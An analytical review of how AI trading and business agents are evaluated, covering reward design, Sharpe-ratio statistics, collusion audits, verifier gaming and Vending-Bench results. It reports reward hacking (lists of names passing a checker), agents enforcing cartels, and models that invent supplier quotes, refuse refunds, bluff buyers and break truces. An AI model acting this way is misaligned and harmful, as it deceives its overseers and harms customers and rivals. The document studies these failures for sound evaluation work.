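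The model may also have learned to take more risk. The index had a higher Sharpe ratio than every trained model in both markets, so, ignoring borrowing costs, an investor could have matched the trained models' returns with less risk by borrowing money to hold more of the index. On the Chinese test, the largest fall from a peak was 4.2 per cent for the index, 9.8 per cent for the untrained model and 10.9 per cent for the model trained on returns alone. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing attempts within a group removes the effect of the overall market, but it removes only the part that all eight attempts share. In a rising market, an attempt that picks riskier shares will still tend to beat the rest of its group.

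### Rewarding the reasoning too

The two repaired versions rely on a three-way check. For each share the model picks, a program finds the passages that mention it and keeps the most relevant ones, which cuts the text for the judge from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000. The judge then gives three scores between 0 and 1 for whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The reasoning score s is their average. Using all three makes it harder to earn a high score with a sensible argument that leads to an unrelated purchase, or with a sensible purchase and invented facts.

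An obvious way to combine the score with the return r is to multiply them. This works for profits, but on a loss it gives more reward to worse reasoning. The scaled reward avoids this with a different formula for each case:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive,

reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative.

The table compares the formulas for a trade that gains 4 points and one that loses 4, each with good reasoning (s = 0.9) and with poor reasoning (s = 0.3). The fixed bonus is r + 2s, and r is assumed to be in percentage points.

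| Reward | Gain, good reasoning | Gain, poor reasoning | Loss, good reasoning | Loss, poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Simple product | 3.6 | 1.2 | −3.6 | −1.2 |
| Fixed bonus | 5.8 | 4.6 | −2.2 | −3.4 |
| Scaled reward | 5.6 | 3.2 | −4.4 | −6.8 |

Poor reasoning cuts the penalty for the losing trade from 3.6 to 1.2 under the simple product but raises it from 4.4 to 6.8 under the scaled reward.

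When Sun and colleagues trained a model on the simple product, its reasoning score averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. They conclude that it had learned to reason badly when it was losing. But the model writes its reasoning before the outcome is known, so it could have learned to do this only in situations where it predicts a loss. Badly reasoned trades may also be more likely to lose, which could explain part of the gap.

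A more general fault in the product is that it gives an agent without skill almost no reward for better reasoning. If the agent raises s by 0.1 on every trade, its expected reward changes by 0.1 times its average return, which is about zero without skill. Under the scaled reward, the same improvement adds 0.1 times the average absolute return, so better reasoning always increases the expected reward.

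The scaled reward has a fault that the paper does not discuss. An agent that explains its gambles well enough to score above 0.75 for reasoning can raise its expected reward just by making them bigger. At the trained model's average reasoning score of 0.974, the formula multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by only 1.03, so a gamble that gains or loses 4 points with equal probability has an expected reward of +0.9. The results do not show whether the model learned to gamble more in this way. On the Chinese test, the largest fall from a peak was 12.0 per cent with the scaled reward, deeper than with returns alone, but it was also 12.0 per cent with the fixed bonus, which does not have this fault.

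The reasoning check also can't detect luck. Sun and colleagues argue that lucky profits will get low reasoning scores because no sound argument leads to them, but a well-argued purchase can also succeed by luck. The scaled reward then magnifies the lucky part of the profit as much as the deserved part.

### When the check becomes a target

The reasoning score is an outside measure for the model trained on returns alone, but not for the two repaired models, because the same judge supplied both their reward and their final score. Their scores of 0.956 and 0.974 show that training raised the score it targeted, but are not independent evidence of good reasoning. On US shares, the best repaired model scored 0.777, close to the untrained model's 0.774, and its hallucination rate was slightly higher, at 8.0 per cent against 6.9. To find out whether the reasoning had improved, the researchers would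 have needed human analysts or a second judge with its own criteria.

Training stopped at a set point to save computing, which leaves open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge. The quality of the judge already made a large difference. When the judge read the whole 30,000 tokens instead of selected passages, the trained model returned 26.45 per cent on Chinese shares, less than the untrained model.

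Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, describe a first attempt, Trading-R0, that rewarded correct trading decisions but scored the reasoning only on its form: headings, section lengths, bullet points and quotation marks. The model learned to write short, repetitive reports padded with stock phrases. Some had perfect headings and balanced sections but contained nonsense or no analysis. The paper describes these failures from a training run without measuring them, so it does not show how common they were.

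Xiao and colleagues then trained the final model in stages, starting with structure, then evidence, then decisions. The evidence stage still has the same weakness. A bullet point earns full marks if it states an opinion of 15 to 90 words and includes some text formatted as a quotation and some formatted as a source. The formula doesn't check whether the quotation appears in the source. For example, the paper's sample report on Microsoft presents as quoted evidence the false claim that the 50-day average price, $388.54, has risen above the 200-day average, $411.72.

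### What four months of returns can show

The best repaired model earned 15.34 per cent on US shares, less than the untrained model's 16.90. The standard deviations across random seeds were 4.29 and 4.01 points. If each model was run five times, the gap is 0.6 standard errors. The repaired model's lead over the one trained on returns alone is 1.4 standard errors, so the claim that it generalises better is also uncertain. Training on returns alone produced a 5-point gain on Chinese shares, which is more than three standard errors.

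These calculations leave out the main source of luck, which is the market. Every run faced the same four months, so the spread across seeds measures only the randomness of training and sampling. If one industry happened to do well that summer, all five runs could have profited from it, and running more seeds would not reveal that.

The standard error of a Sharpe ratio gives an idea of how much the market's luck matters. For ordinary daily ratios, the standard error of the annualised figure is about

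1 / √(years of data).

Four months is a third of a year, so the standard error is about 1.7. A measured ratio of 3.0 is compatible with a true ratio from about −0.4 to 6.4. The test in *Trading-R1* lasted three months, which gives a standard error of 2.0. The final model's ratios on six shares and funds ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, and none is significantly different from zero on its own.

Comparing two models on the same days is more precise, because market luck affects both in much the same way. If the daily returns of two strategies have a correlation ρ and their Sharpe ratios are similar, the standard error of the difference between the ratios is about √(2(1 − ρ)) times the standard error of one ratio. Over four months, the standard error of the difference is 0.55 at a correlation of 0.95, compared with 2.4 for uncorrelated strategies.

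Training on returns alone raised the Sharpe ratio in the Chinese market by only 0.24. If the daily returns of the strategies being compared had a correlation of 0.95, a difference of that size would take about seven years to reach twice its standard error, or about 140 years if the returns were uncorrelated.

Real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, and turbulent days tend to cluster. Ledoit and Wolf (2008) show in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio* that a popular older test for comparing two strategies' Sharpe ratios is not valid under these conditions. Their alternative repeatedly draws blocks of consecutive days from the record, keeping the two strategies' returns for each day together, and recalculates the difference in Sharpe ratios each time to build a confidence interval. If the interval does not contain zero, the difference is statistically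 significant.

*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) compares networks that rank shares with one layer either trained or frozen, and reports the difference in Sharpe ratio with a paired standard error. It also tests whether that difference is smaller than 0.03 in either direction. Passing this test is evidence that training the layer made no practical difference, whereas an ordinary test could fail to show a difference just because it was too short.

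### The best of many attempts

The problem gets worse when a developer tries many versions and reports the best, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose 100 strategies have no skill and their results are independent. After four months, the luckiest will have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.3, or about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is higher than any ratio in the *Trade-R1* results. The best of five such strategies would average 2.0.

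Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by comparing a strategy with the luckiest of N skill-free strategies instead of with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, gives the calculation in full. For T daily returns with a measured daily ratio SR, it is

Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)],

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, and SR₀ is the expected ratio of the luckiest strategy. γ₃ measures whether extreme returns are mostly gains or losses, and γ₄ how common they are. A strategy that makes small, steady profits and occasionally crashes has a negative γ₃, which moves the result towards 50 per cent and so weakens the evidence for a good ratio.

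For example, a strategy with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 84 trading days and returns that follow a bell curve scores 96 per cent if it was the only one tried, 55 per cent if it was the best of ten, and about 20 per cent if it was the best of 100. The score measures how far the strategy stands out from luck, not the probability that it has skill.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* kept a record of every trial. The count was 545 when it evaluated its main strategies over 139 days, so a strategy had to beat a daily ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none came close. Further exploration brought the count to 1,620, which raises the annualized bar to about 4.6.

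Many trials are near copies, and the best of 100 versions of one strategy is less likely to look good by luck than the best of 100 unrelated strategies. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the 20 best of 852 portfolios found by AI agents, and warns that the selection inflates this figure. Because the portfolios are correlated, it treats the correction for 852 independent trials as an upper limit. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates the number of effectively independent trials. This is more accurate if the estimate is good, but a developer could make the correction look smaller by choosing a low estimate.

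Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the selection process directly. A backtest is a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past data. They line up the daily returns of every version the developer tried and divide the period into, for example, 16 equal blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, they find the version that did best in those eight and check its rank in the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which that version ranks below the median in the other eight blocks. If it is near 50 per cent, picking the best performer was no better than picking at random.

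In one example, 74 per cent of the winning versions fell below the median in the blocks not used to select them. The winners always had a positive Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks, but 78 per cent of their ratios in the other blocks were negative. For a real investment strategy, only about 4 per cent of the winners fell below the median. A low percentage does not guarantee a profit, because all the versions may be bad.

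With a trained agent, the blocks must come from days outside the training data. The *Trade-R1* test period lasts four months, so splitting it into 16 blocks leaves about five trading days in each, which is too few for this method to work well.

### Choosing seeds, test periods and variants

A developer who trains an agent on profits should run each version with at least five seeds and report the average, the spread and the result of every run. Choosing the best seed makes each seed an extra chance to get a good result by luck. The developer should also evaluate the trained agent, the untrained model and the index on the same days to allow paired comparisons.

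The test period should begin after the last price used in training. In *Trade-R1*, training ran to the end of June 2025 and each reward depended on prices up to ten days later, so unless the researchers dropped the last examples, some rewards used July prices from the test period. A gap of ten trading days would prevent this. Xiao and colleagues trained their model on data from January 2024 to May 2025, leaving out June to August 2024 for testing. However, later training examples included long-run average prices that still reflected prices from those months.

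The test period also has to be long and varied enough. Detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 at two standard errors takes about four years of daily returns, even for a single strategy chosen in advance. If the developer has tried 100 versions, it takes about nine years to keep the best Sharpe ratio among versions with no skill down to 1.0, according to an approximation in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*. Long tests are difficult with language models, which may remember what happened in markets before their training data ended. Sun and colleagues kept their test short for this reason and acknowledge that it did not cover a full market cycle. If the available record is too short, the returns can't establish whether the agent has skill.

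The developer should count every version whose test results anyone has looked at, including discarded rewards, prompts and checkpoints. Bailey and colleagues found that researchers almost never report this number when they publish backtests. They also explain that testing on a single held-out period does not solve the problem, because it ignores how many versions the developer tried and because an experienced researcher already knows roughly how the market moved in those months. Publishing the daily returns of every version, including the failures, would let others make the corrections themselves.

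## Changing the market to see what the agent has learned

Two agents can earn the same profit by following different rules. Suppose two shops both buy an item for $1 and sell it for $2. One always charges twice its cost. The other matches its competitor's price, which is also $2. Their accounts look the same until the competitor cuts its price or the cost of the item changes. An evaluator can make either change on purpose to find out which rule each shop follows. More months of profit figures from the original market would not reveal this.

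In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) use this method on agents whose prices look like those of a cartel, a group of competitors that keep prices high to share the profit a monopolist would make. High prices alone are weak evidence of a cartel, since agents that misread their market can overcharge too. But a cartel lasts only if undercutting the others leaves a member worse off, since otherwise every member would do it. Tran and Yu therefore force one agent to undercut its rival and measure how the rival responds.

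### Two small markets

The main market is a pricing game in which two firms, each with a cost of $1 per unit, set prices at the same time in every period. More customers buy from the cheaper firm, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. In the Nash equilibrium, where each firm charges the price that is best for it given the other's price, both charge about $1.47. This represents ordinary competition. The firms' joint profit is highest when both charge about $1.93, the monopoly price. A price index puts the competitive price at 0 and the monopoly price at 1, so $1.70 scores 0.5. A profit index does the same for profits.

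In the second market, two traders privately learn the value v of an asset and place orders for it. Other people trade at random. A dealer sees only the total of all orders and sets a price in proportion to it, so large orders move the price against the traders who place them. Market depth measures how much random trading there is. At a depth of 1, if v is 1 and each trader orders 0.71 units, the competitive amount, the price averages 0.67 and each earns 0.24. If both order only 0.53 units, as a cartel would, the price averages 0.50 and each earns about an eighth more. At a depth of 2, an order moves the price half as much, and the competitive and cartel orders both double. A collusion index places the traders' combined orders on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (cartel).

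### Forcing a price cut

The deviation test is a counterfactual replay, the technique that Bansal and colleagues used to rerun days at their wholesaler. Tran and Yu start from a saved moment in a running market, copy the market and both agents, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and let both versions continue with the same random draws. These include the draws that the language models use to choose their words, so in principle the two versions differ only because of the cut. When Tran and Yu made no change, models on their own servers gave the same answer in both versions in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45 per cent, which makes those results noisier.

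Suppose both firms charge $1.81, and in the copy one of them has to charge $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy and still $1.81 in the undisturbed version, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is

(1.81 − 1.63) / (1.81 − 1.63) = 1.

Even a firm that considers only its current profit lowers its price when a competitor does, in this case by 43 per cent of the competitor's cut. A price cut in response therefore shows punishment only if it is larger than that.

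The other half of the test checks whether the price cut is profitable. Under the game's demand formula, the cheating firm gains 0.18 of a normal period's competitive profit while its price is below its rival's. If it then returns to $1.81 while its rival charges $1.63, it loses 0.44. With the later period weighted at 95 per cent, the firm loses 0.24 overall. If the rival never reacted, the firm would keep the 0.18.

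### Changing the units

A scale sweep changes a market in a way that should make no difference to a competent agent. If every cost and price in the pricing game becomes ten times larger, a sensible firm multiplies its price by ten and its index stays the same. Market depth works the same way for the traders, because more random trading changes only the scale of the best orders.

An agent with a fixed habit will not adjust. If each of I traders always orders b times the asset's value, the collusion index at depth s is

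Δ = 2I / (I − 1) × (1 − √I · b / s).

For two traders who always order exactly the value, I is 2 and b is 1. At depth 1 the index is 4 × (1 − 1.41), or −1.66, which looks like much fiercer competition than normal. At depth 2 it is 4 × (1 − 0.71), or 1.17, which looks like a cartel. The traders behave the same way in both markets, but one unit per unit of value is more than the competitive order of 0.71 at depth 1 and slightly less than the cartel order of 1.06 at depth 2.

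Training produced this very habit. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in self-play, where the agent's rivals are copies of itself. At depth 2 it learned to order exactly the value, scored 1.18 and earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. A separate run at depth 1 learned the same rule, scored −1.62 and earned only 0.30 times the competitive profit. An evaluator who saw only the deeper market might have reported a successful cartel. (A third run, at depth 0.5, never settled on the rule and ended close to competition.)

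Passing a scale sweep is weaker evidence than failing one, because an agent can pass by following a fixed rule. A firm that always charges twice its cost, for example, keeps the same index in any currency, although it has learned nothing about its competitor.

### Agents that cannot collude and agents that must

One of the audit's two further checks is a placebo, an agent that has no reason to collude. For example, an agent that trains only on its current period's profit cannot be deterred by later punishment. The check was applied to traders trained with Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is the cartel, these traders scored 0.86. Their placebo versions held back even more and scored 1.24, because of a flaw in Q-learning, which abandons large orders after a few unlucky results.

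Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had looked for punishment by language models in the correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price. Placebos also cast doubt on this evidence. Tran and Yu told the open model gpt-oss-20b to care only about the current period, and it still produced a correlation about twice the one reported for GPT-4.

A positive control, an agent known to punish, shows whether the audit can detect punishment. In the pricing game, the audit easily detects it: a model instructed to answer any price cut with a period at the competitive price lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut. In the trading market, traders instructed to punish responded clearly when they could see each other's orders, but when they saw only the total, their response was too small to distinguish from zero. A finding of "no punishment" is therefore weak evidence in a market where the agents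 can hardly tell that anyone has cheated.

### What the rivals taught

For the main experiment, Tran and Yu used GRPO to train versions of Qwen3-0.6B against different rivals in the pricing game. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit. Tran and Yu then audited each trained agent by pairing it with a copy of itself.

In self-play, the agent learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents, close to the competitive markup of 47 cents. Its reward rose a great deal, and the profits were real. But when all costs and prices became ten times larger, the competitive markup rose to $4.73 and the agent still added about 50 cents. Its profit fell to 11 per cent of the competitive level.

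Another rival copied the agent's previous price. If the agent undercut this rival, it gained customers for one period, but the rival matched the cut in the next, so the agent learned to keep its price high.

A third rival charged the monopoly price but cheated about half the time by cutting it 10 to 25 per cent. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, charging well below the competitive price for one period. This was the most profitable response and earned 5 per cent more over an episode than matching the cuts. The agent never learned it and learned to match the cuts instead.

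The table shows the first run of each kind. The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit.

| Trained against | Price with a copy of itself | Profit index | Share of a 10% cut that the copy matches | Gain to the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself (self-play) | $1.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Price-copying rival | $2.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheating rival | $2.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

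The agents trained against the price-copying rival charge the same price and have the same profit index as those trained against the cheating rival, but only the latter punish cheating. When Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market, the test identified the one that punishes cheating. The self-play row shows that an evaluator needs both parts of the test, because a price cut from near the competitive price loses money even if nobody reacts.

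Repeating the training gave less consistent results. In all nine runs against the cheating rival, the copies followed most or all of a 10 per cent price cut. In seven runs they also held high prices, and in four of those seven the cut lost money, though only narrowly in two. In the remaining two runs the copies pushed each other's prices down, often to cost or below. With only nine runs, the true share of pairs that enforce high prices, as those four did, could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

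The count of four also depends on how long the test lasts. In some pairs the two copies take turns undercutting each other, so the cheating firm is cheaper in one period and more expensive in the next. From a price of $2.00, it gains 0.395 in each period when it is cheaper and loses 0.434 in each period when it is more expensive. The test covers nine periods, and the firm is cheaper in five of them. If the pattern repeats perfectly, the firm gains 0.20 over the test but would lose 0.18 if the pattern went on forever.

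Even where the enforcement works, it is a side effect of a crude copying rule. The agents copy price rises as faithfully as cuts, and cuts of up to 5 per cent usually still pay. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompt, 12 of the 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B agents they tested charged exactly $1.34 in at least nine periods out of ten. That looks more like a general tendency to copy whatever number is in the prompt than an understanding of deterrence.

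The price war was missing because the agents rarely tried it. Each run sampled it between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely for training to reinforce it. The researchers then replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained on it as if the agent had chosen it. All four runs learned to start price wars, but three did so mainly in conditions similar to training. One started a price war over a 20 per cent price cut in period 3 of a session but only matched the same cut in period 51. Training episodes had lasted 16 periods, and the prompt showed the period number.

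GPT-5.2 was the only finished model that punished price cuts without being told to. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of theirs but never carried them out.

### Skill at the customers' expense

Enforcing a cartel is evidence of strategic skill, because the agent has to respond to a competitor's actions and make cheating unprofitable. But nobody should want training to produce this result. Under the game's demand formula, 94 per cent of customers buy something at the competitive price, but only 67 per cent do when both firms charge $2.00. The firms earn more while the market as a whole produces less, and firms that agreed to such prices would usually be breaking the law.

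Economic competence, as defined at the start, requires using permitted means. An evaluator who finds enforcement, or price-fixing like that seen in Vending-Bench, should therefore record it as both a capability and a breach of the rules, and exclude the extra profit from the competence measure. The developer's next step also depends on what the audit finds, because agents that overcharge out of habit may stop once they have better information about demand, whereas agents that punish price cuts need different training or a ban on the behaviour.

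### Restating the problem

Tasks with written answers allow a simpler test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. The model sees which cars each train has and whether the train goes east or west, and it must write a rule that explains the directions. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. A model could also write "train0 goes east", which agrees with every example but doesn't explain the directions. A program that only checks the directions will still accept it.

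To catch answers that list names instead of stating a rule, the researchers rename the trains and cars, leave the colours and other properties alone, and check the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. The puzzle is as hard as before and the model does not answer a second time, so neither difficulty nor bad luck can explain the failure.

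Models trained with automatically checked rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, produced such shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. Together, the models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. Some answers put the list in the form of a rule ("a train goes east if it has car0_1, or car10_1…"). Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the list, but the models may only have been matching the required format.

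These are finished models, so two training runs that used the same starting model and procedure give better evidence of a cause. One run rewarded any answer that matched the original examples, while the other rewarded only answers that still matched after renaming. In the first run, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles diverged midway through training, and the gap kept growing. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The puzzles all come from one family, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

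### Selling in a different market

Renaming and rescaling leave the best decision essentially unchanged. A harder test is to give the agent a market in which it has to decide differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that negotiates with three buyers in separate private chats. It can send seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer, and it doesn't know the buyers' budgets. The reward for a sale is

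(sale price − cost) / (list price − cost),

up to a maximum of 1. Failing to sell earns 0, and breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost, earns −1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on 802 products and tested it on 128 others. One of the test products was a stroller organiser with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. The untrained model talked to one of the three buyers and sold for $19.00, a reward of 0.015. The trained model demanded the list price from all three and sold to the one that raised its offer, for $32.50, a reward of 0.847. It had told the buyers it could not go below $34.99, so an owner would also need to decide whether to allow such bluffing.

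Next, Liu and colleagues changed four things at once. They used five buyers and nine messages, drew every budget from one wide range, let the buyers choose their own opening offers, and took the buyers from three stages of a training run instead of one.

| Seller | Reward, original market | Reward, changed market | Sales made, changed market | Sales to the buyer with the biggest budget, changed market |
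|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.580 | 0.540 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | −0.151 | 0.059 | 73.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 0.400 | 95.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.046 | 0.241 | 91.8% | 69.1% |

The trained model kept most of its advantage over the untrained model, which is good evidence that it learned more than the details of its training market. Its lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 0.46 to 0.14, partly because the changed market was easier. In the original market, buyers had to open at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price whatever their budgets. When they could choose their opening offers, the highest came from the buyer with the biggest budget 63.7 per cent of the time. A seller could therefore do fairly well by talking to whoever opened highest. GPT-5.1 without reasoning seems to have done roughly this, since it contacted only 1.1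 buyers on average.

The trained model may also have carried over a habit that suited the old market better. In training, one buyer could always afford the full list price and the other two never could, so holding out for that price reliably found the right buyer. In the changed market, the budget range implies that in about a third of cases none of the five buyers could afford it. The trained model failed to sell in 29 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 sold in 95 per cent without ever offering to sell below cost, so many of the trained model's lost sales were probably available at a profit. Liu and colleagues describe its failures to sell as strategic selectivity, but walking away earns nothing. Running the same test with budgets that never reach the list price would show whether the trained model can lower its price.

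All the buyers, in training and in both tests, came from one training run that started from the same model as the seller. The results come from a single trained seller, and the nine pricing runs show how much results can change with the random seed. The study provides evidence that the seller's gains transfer to new products and to moderate changes in the same game, but it gives little reason to expect the same gains with human buyers, with other companies' models, or in negotiations over delivery dates and warranties as well as price.

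### Narrow skill or gaming

An agent that fails in a changed market has not necessarily gamed its reward. The self-play pricing agent legitimately earned slightly more than the competitive profit in its own market by selling at sensible prices. Its collapse in a larger currency shows only that its skill was narrow. By contrast, the list of eastbound trains was worthless from the start, but the checker accepted it.

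To tell these cases apart, an evaluator should regrade the same behaviour with a stricter check, as the renaming test does for a written answer. For a shop, the evaluator can recalculate the profit from the original run's recorded actions with the suspected loophole closed, for instance by valuing leftover stock at what a buyer would pay for it. If the gain disappears, the agent was gaming the reward, intentionally or not. If the gain survives but the agent does badly in another business, such as the one Bansal and colleagues kept sealed, its skill is real but narrow.

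Running the agent again under new names cannot show whether it earned its reward legitimately. A purchasing agent may have learned to order from a particular supplier because that supplier was always reliable. Its profits are legitimate, but it would still go wrong if the supplier's name changed.

Grading the same behaviour again is also limited, because the evaluator usually has to suspect a particular loophole first. The train puzzles are unusual because every real rule must still hold after renaming, so one check catches all lists of names, however the model disguises them. Shop accounts have few properties that allow such a check. If the evaluator finds a loophole, the developer can close it and train again from the same starting point, as Helff and colleagues did with their stricter checker, to see whether the agent now learns the work itself.

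## Checking how the profit or score was earned

Reading an agent's messages and actions can reveal loopholes that nobody thought to test for. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, publishes such reviews of models that run its simulated vending machine. These reviews show that agents can reach similar balances by very different means, some of which would be illegal in a real business.

### A year with a vending machine

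The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model could stay on track through a long but simple job. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for instance because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule.

The current version, which Andon Labs describes on its *Vending-Bench 2* page, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after agreeing to a deal, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

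In the solo version, the agent has no rivals. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other, though Andon Labs scores each one separately. Balances from the two versions are not comparable, because rivals in the arena take each other's customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mistakenly gives Claude Opus 5's solo average, $11,182, as its result in competition.

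The table sets the solo balances of five Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beside how they did in the arena and how they behaved.

| Model | Solo balance | Arena result | Refunds and supplier quotes | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | – | Avoided refunds, invented quotes | Organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Earned less than GPT-5.5 | Paid no refunds, invented quotes | Took part |
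| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | No deception found | Took part, less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Invented a quote | Started every cartel in its games |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000, second of three | Paid almost no refunds, invented quotes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Earned more than Opus 4.7 | Paid all refunds, quoted real prices | Took part in some games, refused in others |

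Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. According to the website Claude World, it had been buying from other suppliers too, and it got a 40 per cent price cut by making the claim. In the arena, it recruited its rivals into a cartel. Inc. reprinted an email in which it proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism adds that it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

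Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports much better conduct and much lower earnings. The reviewers found no lying to suppliers and no attempts to gain power over competitors, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. In one game it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent under an agreement with its rivals, and it often threatened a price war against anyone who broke such a deal.

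Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

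Opus 5 then played six arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. In one game, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost all three models $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. Over the six games, though, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one. After ending one agreement with Kimi, Opus 5 waited a week before telling Kimi, and both Opus 5 and Sol undercut Kimi during that week.

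### Restating the profit

A vending company that owes its customers refunds has not earned that money, whatever its bank balance. An evaluator can correct for this by working out what the agent owed and deducting whatever it did not pay:

restated profit = final balance − starting cash − refunds owed but unpaid.

TechRepublic reports that over the six arena games Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in total, or $1.42 a game, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or $109 a game. If the balances above are averages per game and Opus 5 had also owed $109 a game, its profit would have fallen from $6,500 to about $6,392, a drop of less than 2 per cent. Sol's lead would have widened from $400 to about $508, and the ranking would have stayed the same.

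On these assumptions, refusing refunds hardly affected the score. Unpaid refunds would make up a tenth of Opus 5's profit only if it owed about six times what Sol paid in refunds. Opus 4.6 listed refusing refunds as a success in its end-of-year notes and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars. A saving of $500 would be only about 7 per cent of its average solo profit.

Invented quotes can be worth more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. Its existing supplier had refused that price, but the new one matched it. On 2,000 sodas, the 35-cent saving comes to $700. Claude might have saved some of that without lying. If an honest request would have brought the price down to $1.15, the lie was worth 15 cents a can, or $300. An evaluator could estimate this by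 counterfactual replay, replacing the false claim with a plain request for a discount.

Price-fixing may matter most. If a drink costs the shop $1.50 and sells for $2.14, a price rise of 34 per cent, the size of Opus 4.8's, takes the price to $2.87 and the margin from $0.64 to $1.37. The shop then earns more even if it loses half its sales. The accounts don't show this gain separately, so the evaluator has to rerun the game without the agreement to find it. Correcting for the agreement will sometimes raise an agent's profit, because an agent that keeps a truce while its rivals break it loses money.

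### Skill, or a simulator that lets misconduct pass

A profit like Opus 5's has two possible explanations. The agent may be good at business but use its ability dishonestly, in which case better rules or training could make it honest while keeping it competent. Or it may be exploiting a simulator in which misconduct has no consequences, and it would earn less in a market where misconduct had consequences.

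Unpaid refunds look like an exploit of the simulator, because ignoring an email takes no commercial skill and a real operator who did it could face disputed card payments and lose the site. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails, saving tokens as well as money, because there was no clear penalty. The arena gave agents an address for complaints to management, but every message got the same automatic reply saying that management had received the report and might or might not act on it. Management never acted.

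Supplier negotiations are harder to classify. Bluffing about a rival's price can work on human sellers too, and it requires the agent to know roughly what price is plausible. Opus 5.5 once multiplied each price it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list. This tactic was competent but dishonest, and how much it would earn elsewhere depends on how often suppliers ask for proof and how they treat buyers they catch lying.

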